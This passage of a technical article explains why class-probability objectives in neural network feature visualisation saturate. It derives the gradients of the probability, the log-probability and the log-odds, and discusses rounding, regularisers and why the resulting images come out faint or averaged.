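# Saturated outputs in neural network feature visualisation: why images come out poor or averaged, and what the remedies do

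## What is feature visualisation, and what does it optimise?

Feature visualisation, often called activation maximisation, is a method for studying a trained neural network by constructing an image that makes a chosen part of it respond strongly. A researcher picks the part, such as the output for the class "bee", and an optimisation program adjusts the pixels of an image in small steps to increase the response. The finished image suggests which colours, textures and shapes that part responds to. Some images show an easily recognisable object, while others come out faint or generic. The result depends partly on the objective, which is the exact quantity that the program increases.

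### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class probabilities. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Successive layers of arithmetic, whose constants (the weights) come from training, reduce these numbers to one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can take any value, positive or negative. The last step, the softmax function, takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials of all of them:

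$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ its probability. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose a classifier has only three classes, and two different images produce these outputs:

| Class | Logit, image A | Probability, image A | Logit, image B | Probability, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 4 | 0.844 | 1 | 0.997 |
| Fly | 2 | 0.114 | −5 | 0.002 |
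| Car | 1 | 0.042 | −6 | 0.001 |

Image B has the lower logit for "bee" but the higher probability, because the logits of the two competitor classes have fallen much further. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave every probability unchanged. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) chose to visualise logits in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* because a high probability need not mean a high logit.

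The same dependence appears when researchers explain how a network classifies a single photograph. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) maps the pixels that count for or against a class. For similar classes, such as dog breeds, the maps computed from the logits look much alike, but those computed from the probabilities differ because a class's probability also depends on the evidence for other classes.

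Many programs use the logarithm of the probability. The log-probability of "bee" is about −0.170 for image A and about −0.003 for image B; the highest possible value is 0. The logarithm rises whenever the probability rises, so both quantities rank images in the same order. But their slopes differ, which matters because the method described next uses the slope to decide how to change the image.

### The ascent loop

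Training changes the weights of a network to suit a set of images. Feature visualisation holds the weights still and changes the image. One run goes as follows:

1. Freeze the weights at their trained values and choose a target, a number $a(x)$ that the network computes from the image $x$.
2. Choose a starting image $x_0$. Random noise is the usual choice. In a recent application to a classifier that counts bacterial colonies, *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026), the start is a noise image of 128 by 128 pixels, the size of the network's ordinary input.
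3. Run the image forward through the network and read off $a(x)$.
4. Run backwards through the network (backpropagation) to obtain the gradient: for every pixel, the rate at which $a(x)$ would change if that pixel changed slightly.
5. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the target reaches a chosen level or the run has used up a set number of steps.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, write the update as

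$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the step size, which the researcher finds by trial. On its own this rule often ends in high-frequency patterns, noise-like textures that activate the target strongly and mean nothing to a person. Most practitioners therefore add a regulariser $R(x)$, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and move the image against it:

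$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The second step size, $\epsilon_2$, sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for $R$ is the squared L2 norm, the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme pixels. Another is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. *SALVE* (2025) uses both. A regulariser can also be an operation, such as slightly blurring the whole image at each step, and then no gradient has to be computed for it.

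The loop is not guaranteed to find the best possible image, because a deep network's response is a non-convex function of the pixels with many separate peaks. The starting image and the step sizes determine which peak the ascent climbs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made most of the images in their widely used article, *Feature Visualization*, with 2,560 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate. At every step they also shifted the image at random by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again, so that only patterns robust to small movements would survive. Zhu and Cangelosi stopped every run after 1,000 steps. A fixed step count can end a run while the image is still improving. Stopping when the target reaches a threshold doesn't ensure that the image is good either.

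### Targets inside the network and at its output

The loop is indifferent to what $a(x)$ stands for, provided that the network's arithmetic supplies a gradient. Olah and colleagues list five targets, to which the log-probability makes a sixth:

| Target | What the ascent raises | Built-in upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The activation of one unit at one position in the image | Usually none |
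| Channel | The activations of one filter at all positions | Usually none |
| Layer | The squares of all activations in a layer | Usually none |
| Logit | The raw score of one class | None |
| Probability | The softmax output of one class | 1 |
| Log-probability | The logarithm of that output | 0 |

A channel is the set of units that apply the same learned filter at different places in the image. Olah and colleagues made most of their pictures by maximising channels. The layer objective produced the DeepDream images of 2015, in which eyes and animal faces spread over an ordinary photograph. More recent work visualises targets that belong to no single unit. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualises concept directions, which are combinations of activations that correspond to a human concept such as "boat" or "pool table". *SALVE* visualises features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network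 that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once.

The last column of the table shows why saturation mainly affects class outputs. An output saturates when it is so close to its limit that further changes to the image hardly alter it. Softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, and a successful optimisation run brings the target class's probability close to that limit. In most modern vision networks, hidden units and logits have no upper limit. Rectified units, the most common kind of hidden unit, can also have a gradient of zero, but this happens when they are inactive, at the bottom of their range.

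Hidden units in older networks passed their input through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens out near 0 and 1. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) avoided the flat part at the target unit by defining the unit's activation as the sum that enters the sigmoid. The same image maximises both the sum and the sigmoid's output, because the output rises whenever the sum rises. With a softmax class, the image that maximises the logit may not maximise the probability, because the probability also depends on every other logit.

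That dependence can also be a reason to choose the probability. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that an image made to maximise the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also raise the logit for "impala", because the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what distinguishes the hartebeest. Maximising the softmax probability or its logarithm favours images that score one class above the rest.

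### Origins of the method

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat a series of images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular angle. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. An artificial network allows a more direct search because its gradients are available.

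Erhan and colleagues gave activation maximisation its name. They worked with two kinds of network that learn without labels, the deep belief net and the stacked denoising autoencoder, and with small greyscale images: handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. Their objective was the activation $h(x)$ of one hidden unit, under the condition that the image keep a fixed norm $\rho$:

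$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x)$$

Each run began with pixels drawn at random between 0 and 1. After every step, the program rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset, because otherwise the ascent could raise a unit's response simply by increasing the pattern's contrast. The run ended when the activation had almost stopped rising. Nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised Erhan and colleagues, since a unit in the third layer is a highly non-convex function of its input. After a modest change of scale, to patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged on one solution. They suspected that the method had worked earlier because the images were so simple.

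Four years later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a far larger network, a convolutional classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, the standard collection for such work. Labelled training made the choice of target easy, since each class had its own output. They maximised the class score, that is the logit, minus an L2 penalty:

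$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

Simonyan and colleagues started their runs from an image of zeros, which represented the average photograph for this network, and added the average back at the end. The pictures contained recognisable parts of objects. They also tried the softmax probability as the objective and found the results "not visually prominent". They supported this with an argument about competitor classes but no measurements.

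### Synthetic images and photographs

The obvious alternative to optimising an image is to run every photograph in a dataset through the network and keep those with the highest activation. Erhan and colleagues noted that someone must then decide how many photographs to keep for each unit and work out what they have in common. Nguyen and colleagues add in their survey that searching a large collection is laborious, and that the collection may lack the most informative images. Photographs are also ambiguous. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Many researchers look at the nine highest-scoring photographs, but all nine may show just one of several kinds of thing the unit responds to.

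Olah and colleagues base their case for synthesis largely on the ambiguity. An image built from the gradient contains what raises the response, whereas a photograph also contains whatever else was in front of the camera. *Probing the Probes* uses synthesised images to compare two ways of deriving a concept direction, one from a classifier and one from segmented images. The classifier directions produced more background along with the object, such as more water around the boats. Such background is easy to overlook in photographs, where boats nearly always appear with water.

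Synthesis also works when the training images are unavailable, and it gives the experimenter more control, for example to activate two neurons at once and see how they combine. The method extends to living brains. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) trained a model to predict brain-scan responses from a vision network's activations, then optimised images for the predicted response of chosen regions of human visual cortex. The images reliably activated those regions when volunteers saw them in a scanner.

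Photographs have done better than synthetic images in a direct test of how well each shows people what a unit responds to. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) showed participants either synthetic images or photographs that strongly activated a channel, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing would give 50. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. The synthetic images were informative, but ease of reading is a weak reason to make them, and the better reasons are that they help separate causes from correlates and give control over the experiment.

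### High confidence without a recognisable picture

A strong response from the network does not ensure an image that a person can recognise. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) measured this gap for recent methods using CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, as a rough stand-in for a human viewer. One of the methods, DeepInversion, optimises the class output while matching statistics of real images. The two networks it visualised, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, assigned all of its images to the intended class. CLIP classified only 29.9 per cent of the ResNet50 images and 10.0 per cent of the DenseNet121 images correctly, against roughly 70 per cent of real photographs. Two other methods fell short in the optimisation itself, as ResNet50 assigned fewer than a third of their images to the intended class.

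*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) gives an early example of the second case, using softmax probabilities. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran gradient ascent on the softmax outputs of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. They started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added and continued until the network gave the target class a probability of 99.99 per cent. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable, yet they scored higher than typical real photographs. The network's median confidence was 60.3 per cent on 50,000 real photographs, and 86.7 per cent on those it classified correctly. Adding an L2 penalty made the synthetic images more recognisable and lowered their average confidence slightly, to 98.591 per cent. Without the penalty, the probability could rise by at most another 0.0001 when the ascent stopped, and there was very little gradient left to change the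 pixels further.

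## What happens to the gradient when a class probability saturates?

When the AlexNet runs stopped at a probability of 0.9999, little gradient remained because softmax had multiplied it by about 0.0001. The chain rule gives the exact factor for each class objective. It also gives the gradient's direction, which differs between the logit and objectives that depend on the probability.

### The four gradients

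Let $\nabla z_i$ be the gradient of the logit of class $i$ with respect to the image. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes as one pixel value changes. The gradient of the logit objective is $\nabla z_c$, which contains no terms from competing classes.

The probability takes more work. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive its gradient for methods that explain a classifier's decision on a photograph, and the same steps apply here. They begin by differentiating the softmax formula with respect to a single logit:

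$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = p_c(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_j} = -p_c\,p_j \quad (j \neq c)$$

Raising the target logit raises the probability, and raising any competitor's logit lowers it. A change to one pixel moves all the logits at once, so the next step adds up their effects:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\,\nabla z_c \;-\; p_c\sum_{j\neq c} p_j\,\nabla z_j$$

The competitors' probabilities add up to $1-p_c$. Dividing each of them by this total turns them into weights that add up to 1:

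$$w_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_c} = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k\neq c} e^{z_k}}$$

These weights are a softmax over the competitors alone, so the target logit has no influence on them. With the weights in place, a common factor comes out in front:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\,d, \qquad d = \nabla z_c - \sum_{j\neq c} w_j\,\nabla z_j$$

The direction $d$ is the target's logit gradient minus a weighted average of the competitors' logit gradients. The strongest competitor has the largest weight.

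The logarithm of $p_c$ has slope $1/p_c$, which cancels the first part of the factor. The log-odds, $\ell = \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, has slope $\frac{1}{p_c(1-p_c)}$, which cancels all of it:

$$\nabla \log p_c = (1-p_c)\,d, \qquad \nabla \ell = d$$

A program can compute the log-odds straight from the logits. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, derive the formula by inverting the softmax and taking logarithms:

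$$\ell = z_c - \log\sum_{j\neq c} e^{z_j}$$

The second term is the log-sum-exp of the competing classes' logits, a smooth approximation to the largest one. Statisticians call the log-odds the "logit", so the word has two meanings in this literature.

The probability, the log-probability and the log-odds therefore share the direction $d$ and differ only in its multiplier:

| Probability of the target | Log-odds | Factor for $p$ | Factor for $\log p$ | Factor for log-odds |
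|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.000999 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.00009999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Images A and B from the three-class example show the effect on a single pixel. The probability of "bee" is 0.844 for A and 0.997 for B. The fly's logit exceeds the car's by 1 in both images, so both have the same weights, 0.73 for the fly and 0.27 for the car. Suppose that brightening the pixel raises the bee logit at a rate of 0.5 and the fly logit at a rate of 0.3, and lowers the car logit at a rate of 0.1. Then $d$ is about 0.31 in both images. The gradient of the bee probability is 0.041 for A and 0.0010 for B, about 39 times smaller. The gradient of the bee logit is 0.5 in both.

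The same subtraction appears in work on attribution, which marks the parts of a photograph that count towards a class. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves it for Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to draw attribution maps. The map for the target class's probability $p_c$ equals $p_c$ times a sum over the competing classes, where each term is the competitor's probability times the difference between the target's logit map and the competitor's. A region that supports two classes equally cancels out in the difference between their maps. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented a method for showing why a network prefers one class to the others, and found that backpropagating from the softmax output is a simple way to reproduce it.

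Lerma and Lucas also compared maps made from $p$ with maps made from $\log p$. With Grad-CAM they saw barely any difference, as expected from the formulas, because the two gradients differ only by a constant multiple on a single image. The multiple changes from image to image, and they did see a difference with a variant that combines gradients from a sequence of images. An ascent run also passes through a sequence of images.

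### Slow at both ends

The gradient of the raw probability is weak near 0 as well as near 1. A classifier with 1,000 classes and no preference among them gives each a probability of 0.001. The factor there is 0.000999, the same as at 0.999 and about 250 times smaller than at 0.5. If the starting image favours another class, the target's probability starts even lower, and the factor is smaller too. The log-probability doesn't have this problem because its factor is close to 1 at the start.

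A simplified run shows what this costs in steps. Assume that there is no regulariser, that $d$ keeps a constant length, and that the step size is such that plain ascent on the log-odds raises them by 0.1 per step. Ascent on $\log p$ then raises the log-odds by $0.1(1-p)$ per step, and ascent on $p$ by $0.1\,p(1-p)$. Since $1-p = 1/(1+e^{\ell})$, integration gives the number of steps between log-odds $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$:

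$$N_{\log p} \approx 10\,\Big[\ell + e^{\ell}\Big]_{\ell_0}^{\ell_1}, \qquad N_{p} \approx 10\,\Big[2\ell + e^{\ell} - e^{-\ell}\Big]_{\ell_0}^{\ell_1}$$

| Objective | Steps from $p$ = 0.001 to 0.5 | Steps from 0.5 to 0.999 | Steps from 0.999 to 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 10,100 | about 10,100 | about 90,000 |
| Log-probability | 79 | about 10,000 | about 90,000 |
| Log-odds | 69 | 69 | 23 |

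Following the gradient of $p$ for 1,000 steps, the run length that Zhu and Cangelosi used, would raise the probability from 0.0010 to only 0.0011. With $\log p$, the same number of steps would raise it to 0.99. Beyond that point the two objectives are equally slow, and each further tenfold cut in $1-p$ takes about ten times as many steps as the one before. Larger steps would speed up progress near 0 and 1, but steps 250 times larger would be far too coarse in the middle of the range. Adam and other optimisers that rescale the gradient would change these step counts a great deal.

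Øland, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Be Careful What You Backpropagate*, expect softmax saturation to get worse as the number of classes grows, because the sum in the denominator grows. This holds for raw probability at the start of a run: with equal logits, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 for ten classes and 0.000999 for 1,000. At a given $p$ near 1, the factor is the same however many classes there are.

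### Rounding to exactly 1

In exact arithmetic, the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at high enough log-odds they return a probability of exactly 1.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trace how this happens. Standard software subtracts the largest logit from all the others before it takes exponentials, because a large logit would otherwise produce a number too big to store. When the target has the largest logit, its own exponential becomes 1 and those of the competitors add up to $e^{-\ell}$, which gives

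$$p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}$$

The 32-bit format can represent numbers as small as about $10^{-38}$ near zero, but its values near 1 are roughly $10^{-7}$ apart. Once $e^{-\ell}$ falls below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, adding it to 1 gives 1 again. This happens at log-odds of 16.6, and other number formats have their own limits:

| Number format | Log-odds beyond which $p$ comes out as 1 | True $1-p$ at that point |
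|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32 bits | 16.6 | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 64 bits | 36.7 | $10^{-16}$ |

Image B, with log-odds of 5.7, is past the limit for bfloat16. The AlexNet runs ended at log-odds of about 9.2, far below the 32-bit limit, so the shrinking factor is enough to explain their weak gradient.

Rounding removes some parts of the gradient before others. The gradient of the log-probability has a term $(1-p_c)\nabla z_c$ that raises the target and terms $-p_j\nabla z_j$ that lower the competitors. Past the limit, $p_c$ rounds to 1, so the computed $1-p_c$ is zero and the target's term vanishes. The competitors' terms stay nonzero until the log-odds reach about 88, because the format is accurate near zero. Until then, the gradient only lowers competitors. Using the raw probability is no safer, because the backward pass of the softmax has the same fault. Barron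 and colleagues give a minimal example with logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the log-odds are 17.3. Standard functions for the JAX library return zero for the target's log-probability and for its gradient, whose true size is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$.

The surviving terms may still be too small to change the image. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding $10^{-8}$ to a pixel value of 0.5 gives a sum that rounds back to 0.5. Plain gradient ascent then stops completely, although the true gradient is not zero.

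The experimental evidence that the missing target term does damage comes from training, where the weights change instead of the pixels. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call the fault Softmax Collapse. They trained small networks to add whole numbers modulo 113 and counted the training examples for which rounding had removed the competing classes from the softmax sum. Accuracy on new examples stopped improving when the collapse began, and the collapse began earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. Generalisation stopped in much the same way when they set the gradients from the correct class to zero by hand, which makes it unlikely that rounding merely coincided with the end of learning.

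Barron and colleagues fix the fault by rearranging the calculation so that it never adds $e^{-\ell}$ to 1 directly. The target's term then correctly equals minus the sum of the competitors' terms, and it stays accurate until the log-odds reach about 88. However, the gradient is still multiplied by $1-p$, which at log-odds of 17.3 shrinks it to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of its original size.

### Rising logits behind a flat probability

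Barron and colleagues consider such extreme log-odds uncommon in ordinary large-scale training, but a program can easily reach them if it keeps optimising an image for one class. Adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, are made with much the same optimisation loop as feature visualisations. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) tracked the outputs of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, while two attack methods optimised 1,000 adversarial examples for 100 steps. Average confidence jumped to 100 per cent after a few steps and stayed there, while the highest logit kept rising throughout. In a toy problem with two classes, the logit also kept growing as a point moved away from the boundary between them, while the softmax output levelled off.

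Neither attack depends on the size of the softmax gradient. One uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and the other works on differences between logits. The experiment shows that the probability is a poor gauge of how far an optimisation has gone. Because of the attacks it used, it did not test whether plain ascent on the probability would have stalled.

*How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018), an earlier paper by the same group, shows that images with very different logits can all receive a probability of 1. The group altered a photograph of an arctic fox until ResNet-50 classified it as a radio, then continued altering it. Three versions with top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000 all received a probability of 1. The highest logit for any photograph in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and for the radio class about 23. Images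 far outside the network's normal range can therefore be identified from their logits but not from their probabilities.

The probability can also stay low while the target logit rises. Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two classes together and produced images whose top logit was higher than before but whose confidence was lower, because the second class had gained more than the first. Across a larger set of such images, confidence stayed near 0.6 while the optimisation continued. This follows from the formula for the log-odds, because with one dominant competitor the log-sum-exp is almost equal to that competitor's logit, and the probability depends almost entirely on the gap between the two leading logits.

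Funke and colleagues encountered saturation in a search that used no gradients. To find the smallest piece of a photograph that a network could still recognise, their program started from the whole picture, tried slightly smaller or coarser versions, kept the one with the highest probability for the correct class, and repeated this until the probability fell below 50 per cent. Several crops often scored 100 per cent, so the program had no basis for choosing among them. Ranking them by log-odds solved the problem, because log-odds rise whenever the probability rises and have no upper limit. A program has to compute them from the logits, since a probability rounded to 1 would make it divide by zero.

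The log-odds can also be computed for a group of classes. For a picture of a ship, Funke and colleagues accepted five ImageNet classes as correct, including "container ship" and "lifeboat". The log-odds are then the log-sum-exp of the accepted logits minus the log-sum-exp of the rest. In feature visualisation, this would keep closely related classes from counting as competitors. Funke and colleagues used the log-odds only to rank finished crops, so their work supports using the log-odds as a measure but does not show how well they would work as an objective.

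### Saturated hidden units

The gradient can also vanish in the layers before the softmax, because the logit gradient $\nabla z_c$ is itself a product of slopes through those layers. A sigmoid unit with output $s$ has slope $s(1-s)$, the same expression as for a softmax probability, because a sigmoid is a softmax over two classes. At $s = 0.99$ the slope is 0.0099, so a path through two such units multiplies the gradient by about 0.0001.

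Øland and colleagues say that saturation creates flat plateaus where an optimiser slows down or gets stuck. They note that this was part of the reason for adopting rectified units in hidden layers, and ask why designers still accept saturation at the output. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, replacing sigmoid outputs with linear ones cut the median time to convergence from 98.5 to 73.5 passes through the data. But on a set of colour photographs, plain linear outputs did clearly worse than softmax, so removing saturation was not enough to improve training. Some methods also change the zero gradient of inactive rectified units.

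If hidden units are the cause, $\nabla z_c$ is short and all four objectives are affected. When a run stalls, a researcher can look for the cause by comparing the lengths of $\nabla z_c$, $d$ and $\nabla p_c$. A short $\nabla z_c$ suggests that the cause is in the layers below or that the logit has reached a peak. If $\nabla z_c is long but $d$ is short, the target and its competitors are responding to the same changes in the image, and their gradients cancel. If only $\nabla p_c$ is short, the cause is softmax saturation.

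### Too small, or pointing the wrong way

Practitioners often prefer logits to probabilities, and *Feature Visualization* gives two possible reasons. The standard explanation is that the optimiser can raise the probability by reducing the evidence for other classes. The other is that optimising through the softmax is harder. The first explanation concerns the direction $d$ in the formulas, and the second mainly concerns the factor multiplying it.

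A single pixel is enough to show how the direction could mislead. Suppose that brightening it raises the bee logit at a rate of 0.5 and the logits of both competitors at a rate of 1. Then $d$ is −0.5, and the ascent darkens the pixel. The bee logit falls, the competitors fall twice as fast, and the probability of "bee" rises. For a whole image, write $\bar g$ for the weighted average of the competitors' gradients. A small step along $d$ lowers the target logit whenever

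$$\nabla z_c \cdot \bar g > \|\nabla z_c\|^2$$

which requires the competitors' average gradient to be longer than the target's and to point in a broadly similar direction. The algebra does not show how often this happens in a real network.

The algebra does not make the logit gradient the correct one either. Lerma and Lucas add the same function of the image, $t(x)$, to every logit. This changes the logit gradient by $\nabla t$ but leaves the probabilities and $d$ unchanged, because $t$ cancels in the subtraction. Two networks could therefore assign identical probabilities to every image and still yield different pictures when a researcher maximises the same logit. Standard cross-entropy training depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so the training loss does not constrain $t$. The subtraction helps with lookalike classes, such as Nguyen and colleagues' example of the hartebeest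 and the impala, but someone who wants to see everything that raises the class score has reason to avoid it.

The two explanations lead to different predictions, assuming that the run is otherwise sound:

| Change to the run | If the gradient is too small | If the gradient points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| From $p$ to $\log p$ | Quicker start, same slow finish | Same direction, image still poor |
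| From $p$ to log-odds | Image improves | Same direction, image still poor |
| From $p$ to the logit | Image improves | Image improves |
| Larger steps near $p = 1$ | Image improves | Image still poor |

The usual comparison, between probability and logit, changes both the scale and the direction of the gradient, so either explanation could account for a better image from the logit. Comparing the probability with the log-odds is more informative because only the scale changes. With very small steps and no regulariser, ascent on $p$, $\log p$ and the log-odds would move an image along the same path at different speeds. If the log-odds gave good images where the probability failed, the problem would be scale. If both gave equally poor images and the logit gave good ones, that would suggest a problem with the direction. Both problems may also occur in the same run.

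Two things complicate such a test. A regulariser's gradient does not shrink with the softmax factor, so changing the objective changes the balance between them, and the researcher has to retune the penalty each time. Rounding can also change the gradient's direction as well as its scale, because past log-odds of 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, standard software drops the target's term and keeps only the terms that lower competitors.

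## Why can the image come out averaged or poor?

A faded picture, a jumble of object parts and coloured noise are all poor results, but they have different causes. Softmax saturation directly explains only the faded picture, which an overly strong regulariser can also produce.

### Where objective and penalty balance

Most runs combine the class objective with a regulariser $R(x)$, and the image stops changing where their gradients cancel. For the log-probability, whose gradient is $(1-p_c)\,d$, this happens when

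$$(1-p_c)\,d = \nabla R(x)$$

Here $d$ is the gradient of the log-odds, and $R$ includes the strength of the penalty. As the image improves, $1-p_c$ shrinks towards zero. The penalty's gradient does not shrink with it, and for an L2 penalty it grows in proportion to the pixel values. The two sides of the equation can therefore be equal while $d$ is still large and changing the image could still raise the log-odds a great deal. More optimisation steps do not help, because the image has reached an optimum of the combined objective.

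An L2 penalty pulls every pixel value towards zero. Developers often subtract the average training image from every input, so an input of zeros represents that average, which is close to plain grey when the training set is large and varied. On a network trained this way, a run that stops early ends near that average.

A linear classifier with two classes shows the size of the effect. Let the log-odds be $w \cdot x$, where the weight vector $w$ has length 1, and let the penalty be $\frac{0.01}{2}\|x\|^2$, whose gradient is $0.01x$. The length $\|x\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and it measures how strongly the image stands out from the average. Ascent on the log-odds stops where $w = 0.01x$, at an image of length 100. Ascent on the log-probability stops where $(1-p)\,w = 0.01x$. The image again points along $w$, but its length $r$ solves

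$$\frac{1}{1+e^{r}} = 0.01\,r$$

which gives about 3.4. Both objectives produce the same pattern, but the log-probability gives it about 30 times less contrast. The probability of the faint image is already 0.966.

Weakening the penalty helps much less with the log-probability than with the log-odds:

| Penalty strength | Image length, log-odds | Image length, log-probability | Final probability, log-probability |
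|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.4 | 0.966 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 0.9993 |

Each tenfold cut in the penalty's strength makes the image ten times longer when maximising the log-odds, but adds only about 2 to its length when maximising the log-probability. To reach a length of 100 with the log-probability, the penalty's strength would have to be about $4 \times 10^{-46}$, which is too small to represent in 32-bit floating point.

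Ascent on the raw probability can also get stuck at the beginning of a run. Suppose the average image has a probability of 0.001. With the original penalty of strength 0.01, ascent on the log-probability reaches a length of 9.2 and a probability of 0.91. Ascent on the raw probability stops at a length of 0.11, where the probability is still only 0.0011 and the result looks little different from the average image. A far better optimum exists at a length of 9.1, but an ascent that starts from the average image cannot reach it, because the penalty's gradient is larger than the objective's between lengths of 0.11 and 3.7.

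This may be what happened when Simonyan and colleagues tried the softmax probability and found the pictures unconvincing. Their runs started from the average image, so a run that stalled early would have shown mostly that average. They did not report the final probabilities, so we cannot tell whether their runs stalled at the start, stalled near a probability of 1, or failed for another reason.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe the typical result of maximising the log-probability with an L2 penalty as a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour. They explain that if the regulariser is the log-density of real images, the optimum is the most probable image of the class, by Bayes' rule. An L2 penalty amounts to assuming that real images are Gaussian noise around the average image, so on this reading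 the grey picture is the correct optimum under a very poor model of images.

In another example from the same tutorial, the penalty pulls the image directly towards an average. Montavon and colleagues visualised the classes of a three-layer network for handwritten digits and penalised distance from the mean image of each digit. The network classified every result with full certainty, but the images were not sharp. The digits became sharp and realistic only when a learned model of digits replaced the simple penalty. They also warn that if the pull towards any reference image is strong enough, the result converges to that image and loses its information. The full certainty is consistent with saturation, but they did not try the log-odds with the same penalty, so we cannot tell how much of the blur was due to saturation.

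### From low contrast to missing content

In the linear example, increasing the contrast would fully repair the faint picture. This may not work in a deep network, where $d$ changes with the image. If a rectified unit that detects eyes is active only when edges are strong, it contributes nothing to the gradient while the image is faint. A run that stops at low contrast may therefore never produce an eye, and adding contrast afterwards would not create one.

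The type of penalty can also change the content, even in a linear model. Suppose an image has two features with strengths $a$ and $b$, the log-odds are $0.8a + 0.6b$, and the penalty is $0.01(|a| + |b|)$. Ascent on the log-probability stops when $0.8(1-p) = 0.01$, so $1-p$ is 0.0125. The log-probability's gradient for $b$ is then only 0.0075, less than the penalty's 0.01, so $b$ falls to zero. The final image has $a$ at about 5.5 and lacks the other feature. If we maximise the log-odds instead, both gradients stay far above 0.01, so both features grow until the pixels reach their limits. Total variation, in its common form, also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels in proportion to their size, so it could flatten weak edges completely as the class gradient fades. This follows from the arithmetic, but experiments are needed to show how much detail a real network loses.

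Blur can also occur without a softmax. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) report that heavy smoothing in preliminary runs gave a single, centred but blurry object. They were maximising units before the softmax, so the smoothing must have caused the blur.

Without a regulariser, a saturated run leaves the image close to its starting point. If $d$ keeps a length of 1 and a fixed direction, raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.9999 moves the image by a distance of 16.1. In a 224 by 224 photograph, which has 150,528 values, this is a typical change of 0.04 per value. If the run started from noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise would hide the change. A run from the average image would produce something that looks like that image with a faint pattern on top. The AlexNet runs in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* started from the average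 image, and Nguyen and colleagues subtracted it before displaying the results.

### Several facets in one image

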